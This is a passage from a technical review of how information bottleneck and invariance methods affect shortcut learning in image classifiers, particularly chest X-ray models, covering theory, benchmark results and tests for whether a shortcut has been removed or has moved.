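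a · Z_inv + b · Z_spu = (a + Aᵀb) · Z_inv + b · W

If the output falls on the correct side of zero for every value of the noise, it also does so when the noise equals its average, zero. Dropping the term b · W therefore causes no errors, and it lowers the entropy if the noise is independent of the disease signs. The classifier with the lowest entropy has b = 0 and ignores the spurious features. But this step requires the shortcut to have random variation of its own. A tag that varied less than the disease sign would not add more entropy than the sign does.

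The disease signs at a new hospital must also lie within the range of those in training. Ahuja and colleagues prove that if they don't, and a gap separates the healthy from the sick in the training data, no deterministic method can guarantee success. Many boundaries fit through such a gap, and the training data doesn't determine which is right. A classifier trained only on clear cases therefore has no guarantee of success on borderline ones.

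The table gives the guarantees for linear classification as Ahuja and colleagues summarised them in the conference version of their work. Every row assumes that the disease signs stay within the range seen in training.

| Disease signs explain the label | Shortcut stays within its training range | ERM | IRM | IB-ERM | IB-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fully | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
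| Partly | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Partly | No | No | No | No | Yes |

A later, corrected version tightened the condition for ERM and IRM in the top row. The condition now requires that every combination of disease signs and shortcut at a new hospital also occurred in training. If all healthy patients in the training data had square tags, a healthy patient with a round tag is a new combination, even though round tags appeared in training.

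Compression without IRM is guaranteed to work only when the disease signs are fully informative. Ahuja and colleagues think this condition holds for most datasets that people label by looking at the images, because someone labeling a cow looks at the cow and not the grass. They expect exceptions when the object is blurred.

Medical labels often come from something other than the image, such as the laboratory tests used to label the Spanish COVID-19 data. If an infected patient's lungs look normal, knowing the source of the X-ray could help predict the label even after a perfect reading of the lungs. Much of medical imaging therefore seems closer to the table rows in which disease signs explain only part of the label.

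Ahuja and colleagues illustrate this with a label that depends on two binary features and is usually 1 when exactly one of them is present. A spurious third feature predicts the label more accurately. Keeping both real features takes 2 bits and keeping the spurious one takes only 1, so the bottleneck excludes the real ones. A nonlinear encoder could combine the two real features into 1 bit, but the bottleneck would still keep the spurious one because it is more accurate. IRM can help if the spurious feature is more reliable in some environments than in others.

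IRM and compression can also remove different shortcuts from the same data. Suppose the label is a noisy reading of a real feature, and the data contain two spurious cues, a noisy copy of that feature and a noisy copy of the label. IRM excludes the copy of the label when its reliability varies, but permits the copy of the feature. Compression then removes the copy of the feature, because keeping it adds entropy without improving the prediction.

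### From the theorem to trained networks

Entropy is hard to minimise directly, so Ahuja and colleagues penalised the variance of the network's output or of a hidden layer instead, since a low variance keeps the entropy low. Their loss is

Σ over environments { error + λ × (IRM penalty) + γ × variance }

Setting λ to zero gives IB-ERM. The loss uses neither VIB's noisy encoder nor its prior, so the experiments test a related form of compression rather than VIB itself.

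The experiments included two versions of coloured MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour predicts the label during training but not at test time. The table shows accuracy on the test environments.

| Dataset | ERM | IB-ERM | IRM | IB-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, shape fully informative | 60.3% | 71.8% | 61.5% | 71.8% |
| Coloured digits, shape partly informative | 16.8% | 50.2% | 67.0% | 67.7% |
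| Terra Incognita, photographs of wild animals | 49.8% | 56.4% | 54.6% | 54.1% |
| COCO, photographs of everyday objects | 22.7% | 31.7% | 18.5% | 25.1% |

When shape was fully informative, compression raised accuracy by more than 11 points, while IRM raised it by about 1. When shape was only partly informative, IB-ERM scored much higher than ERM, but only about as well as guessing, which would achieve 50% on this two-class task. Compression seems to have stopped the network from relying on colour without getting it to recognise the digit. Ahuja and colleagues treat the photographs as fully informative because they assume the people who labelled them ignored the background, so the photograph results support the theorem less strongly.

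A guarantee about the best solution does not ensure that training finds it. In an artificial task based on telling cows from camels, with grass and sand as shortcuts, IB-IRM made no errors with three training environments. With six, it got 43% wrong, while IB-ERM got 2% wrong. Both methods meet the theorem's conditions on this task, so IB-IRM's failure probably comes from the approximations or the choice of settings.

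Compression can also help by speeding up training. In the two-feature example, ERM eventually stops using the spurious feature, but very slowly. Ahuja and colleagues calculated that, when the two features agree 90% of the time, a network trained with the variance penalty would reduce the spurious feature's weight to 0.001 times the real feature's weight. After the same training time under ERM, it would still be at least 0.09 times the real feature's weight.

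*Conditional entropy minimization principle* reports a related guarantee that its method filters out spurious features, again under suitable assumptions about the data. This guarantee also covers nonlinear classifiers.

### When the shortcut is the cheaper cue

Deng and Jia (2022), in *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, constructed cases in which the real feature (in medical images, the disease sign) is fully informative about the label, but compression still leads the classifier to use the shortcut. In one case, the real feature takes the values −4, −3, −2, 2, 3 and 4 with equal probability, and the label is 1 when the feature is positive. The shortcut takes the values −1 and 1 in one training environment and −0.5 and 0.5 in another, and always has the same sign as the real feature.

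Both features predict the training labels perfectly. A linear code that copies the real feature needs log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits, while the shortcut needs 1 bit within each environment. IB-ERM therefore selects the shortcut. IRM's requirement does not prevent this, because the rule "positive means 1" predicts every label correctly in both environments. In a third environment, where the shortcut has the opposite sign, the same rule gets every label wrong.

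This does not contradict Ahuja and colleagues' theorem, which assumed that the shortcut was a noisy copy of the real feature. Deng and Jia prove that ERM, IRM, IB-ERM and IB-IRM can all fail if a straight boundary separates the shortcut's values for the two labels and the shortcut has lower entropy than the disease signs. Images have many dimensions, and a straight boundary can usually separate a small number of points in a high-dimensional space, whatever their labels. A dataset from a few hospitals may therefore meet the first condition by containing some combination of irrelevant features that predicts the diagnosis perfectly.

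The shortcut has an advantage of 1.58 bits only because the encoder is linear. A nonlinear encoder could record only whether the real feature is positive. That code also takes 1 bit, and on every training image it is identical to the code for the shortcut. Compression then favors neither code, so the outcome depends on the network's design and how it learns. Hoang, Nguyen and Huynh (2026) claim more broadly in *BoRAD* that compression can preserve a shortcut when it predicts the training labels using the least information, but they do not prove it.

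In another of Deng and Jia's examples, the shortcut is constant within each environment and the environment determines the label. The COVID-19 datasets that took infected and uninfected patients from separate sources have this structure. The shortcut's entropy within each environment is zero, so a method that penalizes the sum of these entropies can keep the shortcut without increasing the penalty.

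### Asking a person about altered examples

Deng and Jia's remedy, the counterfactual supervision-based information bottleneck (CSIB), adds a little information that the training labels lack. It proceeds as follows.

1. Train a linear classifier with IB-ERM.
2. Split the input into directions that the classifier used and directions that it ignored.
3. Take one training example and make two altered copies. Set the used directions to a very large negative value in one copy and a very large positive value in the other, and leave the ignored directions unchanged.
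4. Ask a person to label both copies. If the labels differ, the classifier used a real feature and training can stop.
5. If the labels are the same, the used directions do not affect the true answer. Remove them from the data and train again on what is left.

Deng and Jia prove that, under their assumptions, CSIB finds the real features even when the training data come from a single environment. The guarantee requires a linear model whose features lie along directions that a program can separate. The test in the third step resembles DeGrave and colleagues' marker swap, which changed the cue and left the lungs alone. But shifting an X-ray far along one of these feature directions may produce an image that no radiologist can interpret.

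Deng and Jia compared the methods on three artificial datasets. The table shows the classification errors with one training environment.

| How the shortcut compares with the real feature | ERM | IB-ERM | CSIB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher entropy, classes much further apart | 50% | 23% | 23% |
| Lower entropy, classes about equally far apart | 40% | 50% | 0% |
| Lower entropy, classes much closer together | 16% | 50% | 11% |

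The bottom row is direct evidence that compression can create a dependence on a shortcut. ERM mostly relied on the real feature, which separated the classes by a wide margin, whereas IB-ERM relied on the feature with less entropy and did no better than guessing. CSIB's 11% is an average over runs that varied widely, and its best run made no errors. Deng and Jia attribute the variation to using variance in place of entropy.

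They also trained the methods on coloured digits. Colour matched the label for 80% of the images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment. Digit shape matched the label for 75% of the images in all three. ERM and IB-ERM both scored 9.9%, about what a network using only colour would score, while CSIB scored 60.0%. Ahuja and colleagues' IB-ERM had scored 50.2% on very similar data, so the strength of the penalty and other training choices probably matter a great deal. Compression alone did not produce a classifier that used digit shape in either experiment.

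### Two ways to be wrong at a new hospital

Even if a bottleneck drops part of a shortcut, its code can become less reliable elsewhere. Federici, Tomioka and Forré (2021), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts*, explain how by splitting the error on new data into two parts:

test error ≤ information lost + latent test error

The information lost is the information about the diagnosis at the new hospital that the image contains but the code does not. The latent test error measures how far the classifier's probabilities are from the correct ones for that code at the new hospital. If the encoder adds no noise, the two sides are equal.

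Federici and colleagues attribute the latent test error to concept shift, a change in the probability of the label given the same input. They measure this shift as I(Y;t|Z), where t records whether an example comes from the training or test data. If I(Y;t|Z) is zero, knowing t adds no information about the label beyond what the code Z provides.

The table gives these quantities, in bits, for the invented dataset with a 95% tag and a 90% sign. The calculation assumes a new hospital with random tags and as many test patients as training patients.

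| What the code keeps | Concept shift | Information lost | Latent test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.09 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Tag | 0.21 | 0.53 | 1.20 |

Compressing the code from both cues to the tag alone makes every column worse. Federici and colleagues show that reducing the latent test error requires discarding some information that was useful in training, which in this example is the tag. But the bottleneck does not favor reliable cues, so discarding more information can increase the concept shift.

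They compare the bottleneck with three criteria that use a recorded environment E, such as the hospital.

| Criterion | Requirement | Method based on it | Does it limit concept shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information bottleneck | Low I(X;Z) | VIB | No general guarantee |
| Independence | I(E;Z) = 0 | DANN | No general guarantee |
| Sufficiency | I(Y;E\|Z) = 0 | IRM | Yes, if only the environment determines which data enter training |
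| Separation | I(E;Z\|Y) = 0 | CDANN | Yes, apart from a change in disease rates, if environment and label determine which data enter training |

Independence requires that the code contain no information about the hospital, even if real information about disease is lost. Sufficiency allows the code to contain information about the hospital, but requires that the same code correspond to the same disease risk at every hospital. Separation requires that sick patients have the same distribution of codes at every hospital, and that healthy patients do too. CDANN is designed to achieve separation using the same method as DANN, except that its second network also receives the true label.

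The guarantees for sufficiency and separation carry over to a new hospital only if the property that training enforces still holds there. They also depend on recording the right environment. If the shortcut comes from the ward but the data record only the hospital, a method can satisfy its criterion on the recorded environments and still keep the shortcut.

Federici and colleagues tested the criteria on three versions of coloured digits. Sufficiency and separation both worked on the original version. When the environment also affected how often each digit appeared, only sufficiency worked. When the environment affected how often each label appeared, only separation removed the latent test error without discarding everything in the picture. This last case resembles data from hospitals that have different disease rates but whose sick patients look alike.

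Trained networks did not always match these results. On the original digits, VIB departed from the exact bottleneck, and the network's design influenced whether it discarded colour, shape or handwriting style. IRM fell well short of what sufficiency allows on both altered versions, and unstable training hampered CDANN. When the environment affected how often each digit appeared, independence and separation were no better than discarding information blindly with VIB. A method designed for the wrong kind of shift can therefore lose its theoretical advantage over plain compression.

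### Compressing the rule instead of the image

A metal tag and a subtle lung pattern can each take up 1 bit of a code, but a network may need far more examples to learn the pattern. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, account for this by counting the bits needed to describe the classifier's rule. Under the minimum description length principle, the best rule p for N training examples is the one with the smallest total

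L(p) + N × (average cross-entropy per example)

L(p) is the length of the rule. A simple rule takes few bits to describe, but a more accurate one saves bits on every example. As the number of examples N grows, the total savings can exceed the extra bits needed to describe a longer rule, so the preferred cue can change independently of β.

Marty and colleagues estimate L(p) by training networks on increasing amounts of data and adding up how much their error on new examples exceeds its final level. By this measure, a rule is simple if a network learns it quickly. They predict that below a certain amount of data, a network uses a simple shortcut instead of a real feature that is more accurate but more complex. Above a second, larger amount, they predict that it may adopt an even more complex cue that reveals the environment and further improves predictions on the training data.

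The team tested this on digits with a colour as the simple shortcut and a watermark as the complex one. Each environment had its own collection of random watermark patterns, which a network had to memorise before it could use them. In one set of experiments, networks switched from colour to shape as the training data grew. In another, they relied most on shape with a moderate amount of data, then switched to the watermarks. The team detected these switches by shuffling one feature at a time and measuring how much accuracy fell. Across all settings, the correlation between the predicted and observed switching points was 0.976. Larger watermark collections delayed the switch, as the theory predicted.

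More data could therefore help a medical classifier stop relying on an easy tag, but still more data could let it learn a faint pattern across the whole image that identifies the hospital. Marty and colleagues suggest that limiting the training data can sometimes protect against this complex cue. They also suggest that pretraining on varied data could make a complex real feature easier to learn, so that the network needs fewer labelled examples.

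The theory mostly compares rules that use separate cues, but Marty and colleagues acknowledge that real networks can combine partly predictive ones. This matters even when the disease sign is the stronger cue. Suppose the sign agrees with the diagnosis 95% of the time and takes 2,100 bits to describe, while a tag agrees 90% of the time and takes 100. If a learner could use only one, it would switch from the tag to the sign at about 11,000 images. But if a rule that uses both takes 2,200 bits, only 100 more than the sign alone, it becomes the shortest option overall at about 7,000 images, and the sign alone is never the best choice.

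## Measuring whether a shortcut is gone or has moved

Compression has removed a shortcut if the network's predictions no longer depend on it. Suppose a bottleneck is meant to stop a pneumonia classifier from using the metal tag in the corner of an X-ray. The network may start to rely on another cue, such as the brightness typical of one hospital's scanner. Information about the tag may also disappear from the compressed code but still reach the prediction by another route, such as a connection that bypasses the bottleneck. Or the errors may shift to other patients, so that the network misses fewer cases at one hospital but more among older people. In all three cases the shortcut has moved, but the overall AUROC may not distinguish this from removal.

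### Probes on each layer

Researchers can train a probe on every layer to find out how far into the network a cue survives. Finding the cue does not show that the network uses it, as Glocker and colleagues demonstrated for race. A failed probe suggests that the cue is gone from that layer, but the probe may be too simple to find it.

In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) attached 17 probes to the image network of MedCLIP, a vision-language model for chest X-rays. They froze MedCLIP's weights, trained the probes to predict a disease, and measured each probe's confidence as the distance of its predicted probability from 0.5. For a collapsed lung in ChestX-ray14, confidence stayed low until the 13th block of layers and then rose sharply in patients with the disease. Among patients without it, confidence was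 higher if the image showed a chest drain. In the Spanish dataset PadChest, confidence rose as early as the third block, which may reflect differences between two makes of scanner.

These depths match an earlier experiment by Boland and colleagues, who added artificial shortcuts to medical images. Noise spread across the whole image affected early layers, while a small red square affected late ones. But in the MedCLIP study, the late rise also occurred in patients who had a collapsed lung and no drain, so it may just mark the depth at which probes can detect the disease. The scanner evidence is weaker still, because one make of scanner supplied only four test images of a collapsed lung, and its images also carried a letter R. To locate a shortcut, researchers would need probes that predict the cue as well as the disease.

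*SHORTKIT-ML* combines probes with other methods to test for information about an attribute A in the code Z beyond what the diagnosis Y explains, or I(Z;A|Y) > 0. It applied 13 detectors to codes from seven pretrained networks for CheXpert images and four for MIMIC-CXR images. On CheXpert, six to eight detectors flagged sex, and six or seven flagged age and race. On MIMIC-CXR, five or six flagged sex, and at least five flagged age and race.

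Three of the 13 detectors also always raised an alarm on artificial codes that contained no information about the attribute. Without them, the CheXpert counts fall to between three and five of ten for sex, and to three or four for age and race. For three of the four MIMIC-CXR networks, only two detectors still raise an alarm for age and race, and one of these always raised a false alarm on artificial codes of 512 numbers, the largest size tested. Requiring seven detectors to agree eliminated the false alarms in the artificial data but missed weak effects, and none of the MIMIC-CXR results for the full set of patients would meet that standard.

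The probes recovered sex from most of the networks but never race. *SHORTKIT-ML* suggests that the codes contain information about race in a form a linear probe cannot read. However, Glocker and colleagues recovered race from chest X-ray codes with a linear probe, so the small samples (2,000 images or fewer) or the threshold for raising an alarm could also explain why these probes did not find race.

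### Changing the cue or covering the anatomy

In an editing test, researchers change only the cue and check whether the prediction changes, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped lead markers. If the prediction stays the same, the network probably does not depend on the cue.

A test that counts changed predictions can miss a shortcut when several cues point to the same answer. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs in pictures with eight artificial shortcuts. Changing one shortcut rarely changed the predicted animal, because the other seven still pointed to the original answer. Counting changed answers revealed no shortcuts in three of five runs, whereas measuring the shift in the network's raw output revealed all eight. An auditor should therefore record the change in the predicted log-odds, even if the diagnosis stays the same.

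The edit itself can also fail. In another of Alavi's experiments, an image generator replaced backgrounds and an automatic checker approved the results, but only 14% to 43% of the approved edits switched the type of background. A network that relied on the background could pass such a test. Almost any large edit can also shift a prediction, so the test needs a control edit that replaces the background with another of the same type, such as one forest with another. DeGrave and colleagues used random patches as their control.

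When the cue is unknown, researchers can cover the anatomy instead. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, made five versions of each of 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest. One version showed the full image. Two hid the lungs, either along their outline or under a rectangle, and two showed only the lungs, cut out in the same two ways. The rectangle matters because masking along the outline still reveals the lungs' size and shape. The team trained a DenseNet-121 on each version and tested each model on all five.

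Networks trained on chest X-rays with the lungs covered by a rectangle still detected pneumonia with an AUROC of 74%. For fluid around the lungs, every network scored between 85% and 93% on the version of the images it had trained on. A simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam scored 60% for pneumonia and 72% for fluid. A radiology resident found only 2 of 35 cases of disease in images with the lungs hidden. For all five conditions tested, the networks trained on full images also did better with the lungs hidden than with only the lungs visible.

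This is strong evidence that the images contain usable cues outside the lungs, but some of those cues are legitimate, such as fluid around the lungs or an enlarged heart between them. The network trained on full images may also have failed on lungs alone partly because its training images had no large black areas. On ChestX-ray14, the networks trained with the lungs covered by a rectangle scored only 52% to 58%, which suggests that most of what they had learned was specific to PadChest.

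Sourget and colleagues then applied the same method to glaucoma, an eye disease that doctors recognise partly from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. The AUROC was 78% for networks that saw only the disc, 58% when the disc was hidden along its outline and 44% when it was hidden under a rectangle, which gave no sign of a shortcut. Doctors can use the ratio between the disc and the hollow at its centre as a sign of glaucoma, but not the size of the disc alone. When the team enlarged the visible area in only the healthy or only the sick group's images, even the smallest enlargement raised the disc-only network's AUROC to 100%, so the network evidently responded to the size of that area. The enlargement also added a rim of tissue from outside the disc, so the result does not prove that a network trained on full images would judge by disc size.

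A saliency map could not have distinguished a network that measures disc size from one that uses the hollow, because it would highlight the disc for both. Saliency maps did reveal that networks used pacemakers as a cue for an enlarged heart, but they are less suited to finding a scanner's noise, which covers the whole image. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes a method that names concepts instead of highlighting pixels, and a named concept is easier to turn into an editing test. For a model that separated normal from abnormal chest X-rays in CheXpert, one of the top concepts was "wiring", which covered pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads.

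Comparing codes is also unreliable. In the glaucoma network, the code of a full image was much more similar to the code of the same image without the disc (0.97) than to the code of the disc alone (0.69). Sourget and colleagues attribute this to the number of pixels the images share.

### Reversing one cue at a time

A balanced test set has no link between the cue and the diagnosis, and an inverted test set reverses the link found in training. In the two-hospital example, a classifier that reads only the tag scores at chance on balanced images and below chance on inverted ones, while one that reads only the disease sign scores the same on both as on ordinary images. Equal scores alone don't show that a classifier reads the disease sign, since one that guesses gets 50% on every set. A classifier can also do well on inverted images by using another shortcut that still predicts the diagnosis.

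*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduces a dataset that exposes this problem. Each picture shows a city or country car, a city or country background, and an object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In training, the background and the object each match the type of car 95% of the time, independently of each other. The table shows accuracy on pictures with this mix, and how many percentage points accuracy falls when the background, the object or both don't match the car. Some methods use labels that record these cues in each picture.

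| Training method | Accuracy | Drop, background mismatched | Drop, object mismatched | Drop, both mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| GroupDRO, background labels | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| GroupDRO, object labels | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| GroupDRO, both labels | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| CutMix, which pastes parts of one picture into another | 96.6% | 45.0 | 4.8 | 86.5 |
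| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

Suppressing one shortcut more than doubled the damage from the other. In the most extreme case, discarding pictures until the object no longer predicted the car raised the drop from changed backgrounds to 60.2 points. The last row is Li and colleagues' own method, which trains a separate final layer for each kind of altered image and requires all the shortcuts to be identified in advance. On ImageNet, where the shortcuts arose naturally, the side effects were mostly much smaller. For example, altering textures increased the drop from changed backgrounds only from 5.2 to 5.7 points.

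Li and colleagues conclude that suppressing one shortcut increases reliance on another. Alavi shows that, in a simplified linear model, the same pattern of errors can arise without that increase. Suppose a classifier identifies a car's type by adding up evidence from the car (2 points), the background (1.5) and another object in the image (2.5). If only the object points to the wrong type, the total is 2 + 1.5 − 2.5 = 1, and the classifier is right. If training removes the background's influence, the total falls to 2 − 2.5 = −0.5. The classifier is now wrong because the background no longer offsets the object, even though the object counts for no more than before.

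If both cues are wrong, removing the background raises the total from −2 to −0.5. This fits the GroupDRO results, where accuracy with both cues mismatched rose from about 28% to about 40%. CutMix instead lowered that accuracy to about 10%, so it probably did make the network rely more on the background.

Alavi found the predicted pattern in photographs of birds with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. Training on randomised backgrounds raised accuracy in the worst group from 66.5% to 93.4%, but lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% where only the watermark was misleading. In the experiment with eight artificial shortcuts, neutralising four reduced accuracy by an average of 42 points in groups where only the other four were misleading. On Li and colleagues' car pictures, a method that had exact edits for both shortcuts closed all three gaps. Alavi recommends reporting accuracy for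 every combination of misleading cues, because the worst group can improve while others get worse.

### Error rates in patient groups

Comparing error rates between patient groups shows whether errors have moved, but not why. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test for whether a patient attribute causes a difference in error rates. The test works even for an attribute such as age, which can legitimately help with a diagnosis.

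The team trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs and added a second output that predicted the patient's age. They then strengthened or reversed the training signal from that output, so that some networks learned more about age and others less. They trained five networks at each of 25 settings, for a total of 125. For each network, they trained a probe to predict age from the frozen code and measured how strongly the rates of missed disease and false alarms varied with age. If age acts as a shortcut, networks that contain more age information should be less fair.

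The table gives the rank correlation between age information and unfairness. A positive value means that networks with more age information were less fair.

| Training data | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Original chest X-rays | 0.22 |
| Sick patients 11 years older on average | 0.67 |
| Ages of sick and healthy patients matched | −0.12, not significant |

Among networks whose probes predicted age about equally well, with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, performance varied by 1.6% per decade of age after training on matched patients and by 47% per decade after training on the biased data. Probes alone would have missed this difference. The same test found that race acted as a shortcut in detecting an enlarged heart.

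A network for skin diseases recognised acne less well in older patients, and its code contained much information about age. But the correlation was only 0.18 and not significant, so Brown and colleagues considered other causes, such as acne looking different in older patients. The correlation that counted as evidence of a shortcut in the X-rays was only slightly higher, at 0.22, so the two results are more alike than the different conclusions suggest. The test can also mislead if the settings barely change how much age information the code contains or if some groups are small, and it covers only attributes that someone recorded.

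### The smallest useful set for a bottleneck

To tell whether a VIB has removed a shortcut or moved it, a study needs at least an editing test, error rates for every combination of diagnosis, cue and patient group, and a probe on the compressed code. It should compare networks of the same design with and without compression, over several training runs. The table shows the expected results for a hospital tag.

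| What compression did | Log-odds when only the tag changes | Error rates | Probe for the tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the shortcut | Stay the same | No group does worse than before | Fails, or finds a tag that the prediction ignores |
| Left it in place | Change | High where the tag is misleading | Succeeds |
| Moved dependence to another cue | Stay the same | Higher where the other cue is misleading | Usually fails |
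| Moved it to another part of the network | Change | High where the tag is misleading | Fails |
| Moved errors to another patient group | Stay the same | Higher in that group | Usually fails |

The network must also recognise the disease among patients with the same tag, because a network that guesses would pass the editing test. If developers plan to switch off the noise in clinical use, they have to run all three measurements without it.

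Brown and colleagues' procedure does not apply directly to β, the weight on compression, because raising β can remove information about the disease along with the tag. A change in fairness could then come from either loss. All three measurements can also miss a cue that nobody recorded. Covering the lungs may reveal such a cue. Testing at another hospital may also reveal it, unless the cue predicts the disease there too.

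## Bottleneck experiments on benchmark images

A network that learns a shortcut can keep less information about each image than it did earlier in training. Adnan, Ioannou and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring Shortcut Learning using Mutual Information*, observed this in networks that sorted handwritten digits into odd and even. They added a small white patch to one corner of every even digit in the training data, so the patch alone gave the right answer. During training, their estimate of I(X;Z) rose and then fell sharply. Once the estimate began to fall, the loss on digits without patches grew. A saliency map showed that the network was mainly using the patch.

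The team used ordinary training with no penalty on I(X;Z), so the compression happened without a bottleneck. In their interpretation, the network first explored solutions that would have worked on clean digits, then found the patch, which let it discard almost everything else.

A network without noise can have an infinite I(X;Z), so Adnan and colleagues calculated an upper bound on it for an idealised case, an infinite collection of infinitely wide networks, each trained with squared error from different random starting weights. For any one image, the outputs of these networks follow a normal distribution. The neural tangent kernel, a function that describes how a training step on one image changes the output for another, determines the mean and spread of that distribution at each moment of training. The spread between networks serves as the noise does in a VIB encoder, which allowed the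 team to calculate the bound.

The estimate therefore describes a collection of networks rather than the code inside any one of them. Infinitely wide networks also barely change their internal features during training, whereas a practical network might develop a detector for the patch. Adnan and colleagues acknowledge the restriction to infinite width and treat the rise and fall of the curve as more meaningful than its exact values.

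They also made the patch less reliable by adding it to only some of the even digits. When 80% of the even digits have the patch, a network that uses only the patch classifies about 90% of all digits correctly. The more reliable the patch was, the lower the final I(X;Z). But with a partly reliable patch, I(X;Z) did not fall much during training. Most medical shortcuts, including chest drains, are only partly reliable, so a developer who relied on a sharp fall in I(X;Z) to detect a shortcut could easily miss it.

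The team then selected images from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, so that everyone tagged as male had black hair and everyone tagged as female had blonde hair. I(X;Z) levelled off on these images, but kept rising to a higher level on portraits without this link. Recognising that a level is low requires a comparison with clean data, which a hospital may not have. A low level also does not necessarily indicate a shortcut, since the answer "odd" or "even" takes 1 bit whether it comes from the patch or from the digit.

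In these experiments, the networks that relied on the patch had codes that held little information, and a penalty on I(X;Z) favours such codes. This is a reason for caution about VIBs, although the experiments don't show what a VIB would do.

### A VIB and a cue it does not need

The theory favours compression most when one feature completely determines the label. Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021) trained a small VIB on an artificial task of this kind in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*. Each example has two numbers and a label of +1 or −1. The first number is between 0 and 10 for one label and between −10 and 0 for the other, so its sign always gives the correct label. The second is between −1 and 1, and its sign gives the correct label 90% of the time.

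An exact bottleneck would keep only the sign of the first number, which takes 1 bit. The trained VIB used the second number as well, and the team could fool it by shifting that number by 1 in the wrong direction. They suggest that the training procedure, the approximations in the VIB loss or the competition between its two terms may be responsible, but they did not establish the cause. The experiment used one very small network and a single random seed, but it directly tests whether a VIB drops a cue it doesn't need, and the VIB failed under conditions that should have suited it.

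A second artificial task gave a more encouraging result. One feature agreed with the label 95% of the time, while 100 others were each only weakly related to the label but together could identify it about 99.9% of the time. The team then reversed the link between the weak features and the label. The VIB performed better than a linear classifier without a bottleneck, but only when its noise was on, so a clinic that switched the noise off could lose this benefit.

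Korshunova and colleagues mainly studied adversarial robustness, the ability to withstand small changes to an image designed to cause an error. Earlier work, including Alemi and colleagues' original VIB experiments, had reported large improvements in robustness. Alemi was also on Korshunova's team, which re-examined those results.

A common attack uses the network's gradient to find a change to each pixel that increases the loss. On handwritten digits, the team let the attack change each pixel by up to half the range from black to white. That is enough to turn every image the same grey, so no classifier should get more than about 10% right. The VIB networks scored higher, so the attack had failed to find changes that would fool them. When the team limited the changes to a fifth of the range but used a stronger attack, restarted from many random points, accuracy fell to zero. With still smaller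 changes, the VIB networks could do worse than networks without a bottleneck.

The bottleneck had made the gradient unreliable for directing the attack, a problem known as gradient obfuscation. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the strongest attacks reduced ordinary networks to zero accuracy. The accuracy of networks with Fischer's conditional bottleneck varied widely between training runs, and the best reached 15.8%. Korshunova and colleagues call the overall evidence inconclusive, since some of the bottleneck networks did significantly better than ordinary ones.

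An adversarial attack can alter any pixel, so resistance to it would not show that a network ignores a hospital tag.

### Unseen styles and collections

Much of the case for bottlenecks comes from domain generalisation, in which researchers train on several kinds of image and test on another kind. PACS, a standard benchmark, contains photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes, such as dogs, guitars and houses. VLCS has five classes and combines photographs from four collections. For both benchmarks, researchers train on three domains, test on the fourth, and repeat this until they have tested on each domain.

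*Learning to Learn with Variational Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2020) uses these benchmarks to compare a classifier without a bottleneck, the same classifier with a plain VIB, and MetaVIB, the paper's own version of VIB. The table gives accuracy on the domain left out of training.

| Unseen domain | No bottleneck | VIB | MetaVIB |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, photographs | 90.3% | 90.2% | 91.9% |
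| PACS, art paintings | 68.1% | 69.9% | 71.9% |
| PACS, cartoons | 70.3% | 71.0% | 73.2% |
| PACS, sketches | 61.8% | 62.4% | 65.9% |
| PACS, average | 72.6% | 73.4% | 75.7% |
| VLCS, average | 73.4% | 74.0% | 74.5% |

Plain VIB raised the average by 0.7 points on PACS and 0.6 on VLCS. Most of the VLCS gain came from one of its four collections.

Besides compressing, MetaVIB encourages images of the same class to have similar codes across domains. At each training step, it treats one training domain as unseen and uses images from the others to estimate what the codes for each class should look like. It then penalises the distance between the codes of images in the held-out domain and the estimate for their class. Du and colleagues point out that plain VIB, which uses the same prior for every image, has no explicit mechanism for bringing domains together, so its codes may differ across domains.

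MetaVIB's objective is therefore close to the separation criterion, under which dogs should have the same distribution of codes in every domain. This discourages the encoder from keeping a cue that accompanies dogs in cartoons but not in photographs. However, a cue that accompanies dogs in every training domain already satisfies the criterion. If pneumothorax patients at all the training hospitals had chest drains, MetaVIB would not discourage the encoder from keeping the drain as a cue.

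The strength of compression also affected accuracy. On PACS, MetaVIB averaged 73.9% with β at 0.001, 75.7% at 0.01, 73.5% at 0.1 and 72.0% at 1. The strongest setting did slightly worse than no bottleneck. Du and colleagues attribute the peak to codes that keep only what the prediction needs. But they did not plant a shortcut or change one cue at a time, so it's unclear from the accuracies which cues disappeared at each setting.

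### Keeping every cue

In *Enhancing Multiple Reliability Measures via Nuisance-extended Information Bottleneck*, Jeong, Yu and colleagues (2023) argue that plain VIB keeps too little information. They think a robust code should contain every signal in the image that is correlated with the label, because a network that has kept only a few shortcuts has no other signals to use when those fail.

Their method, the nuisance-extended information bottleneck (NIB), adds a second code, Zₙ, for whatever does not help to predict the label. It maximises

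I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z) − I(Zₙ;Y) + α I(X;Z,Zₙ)

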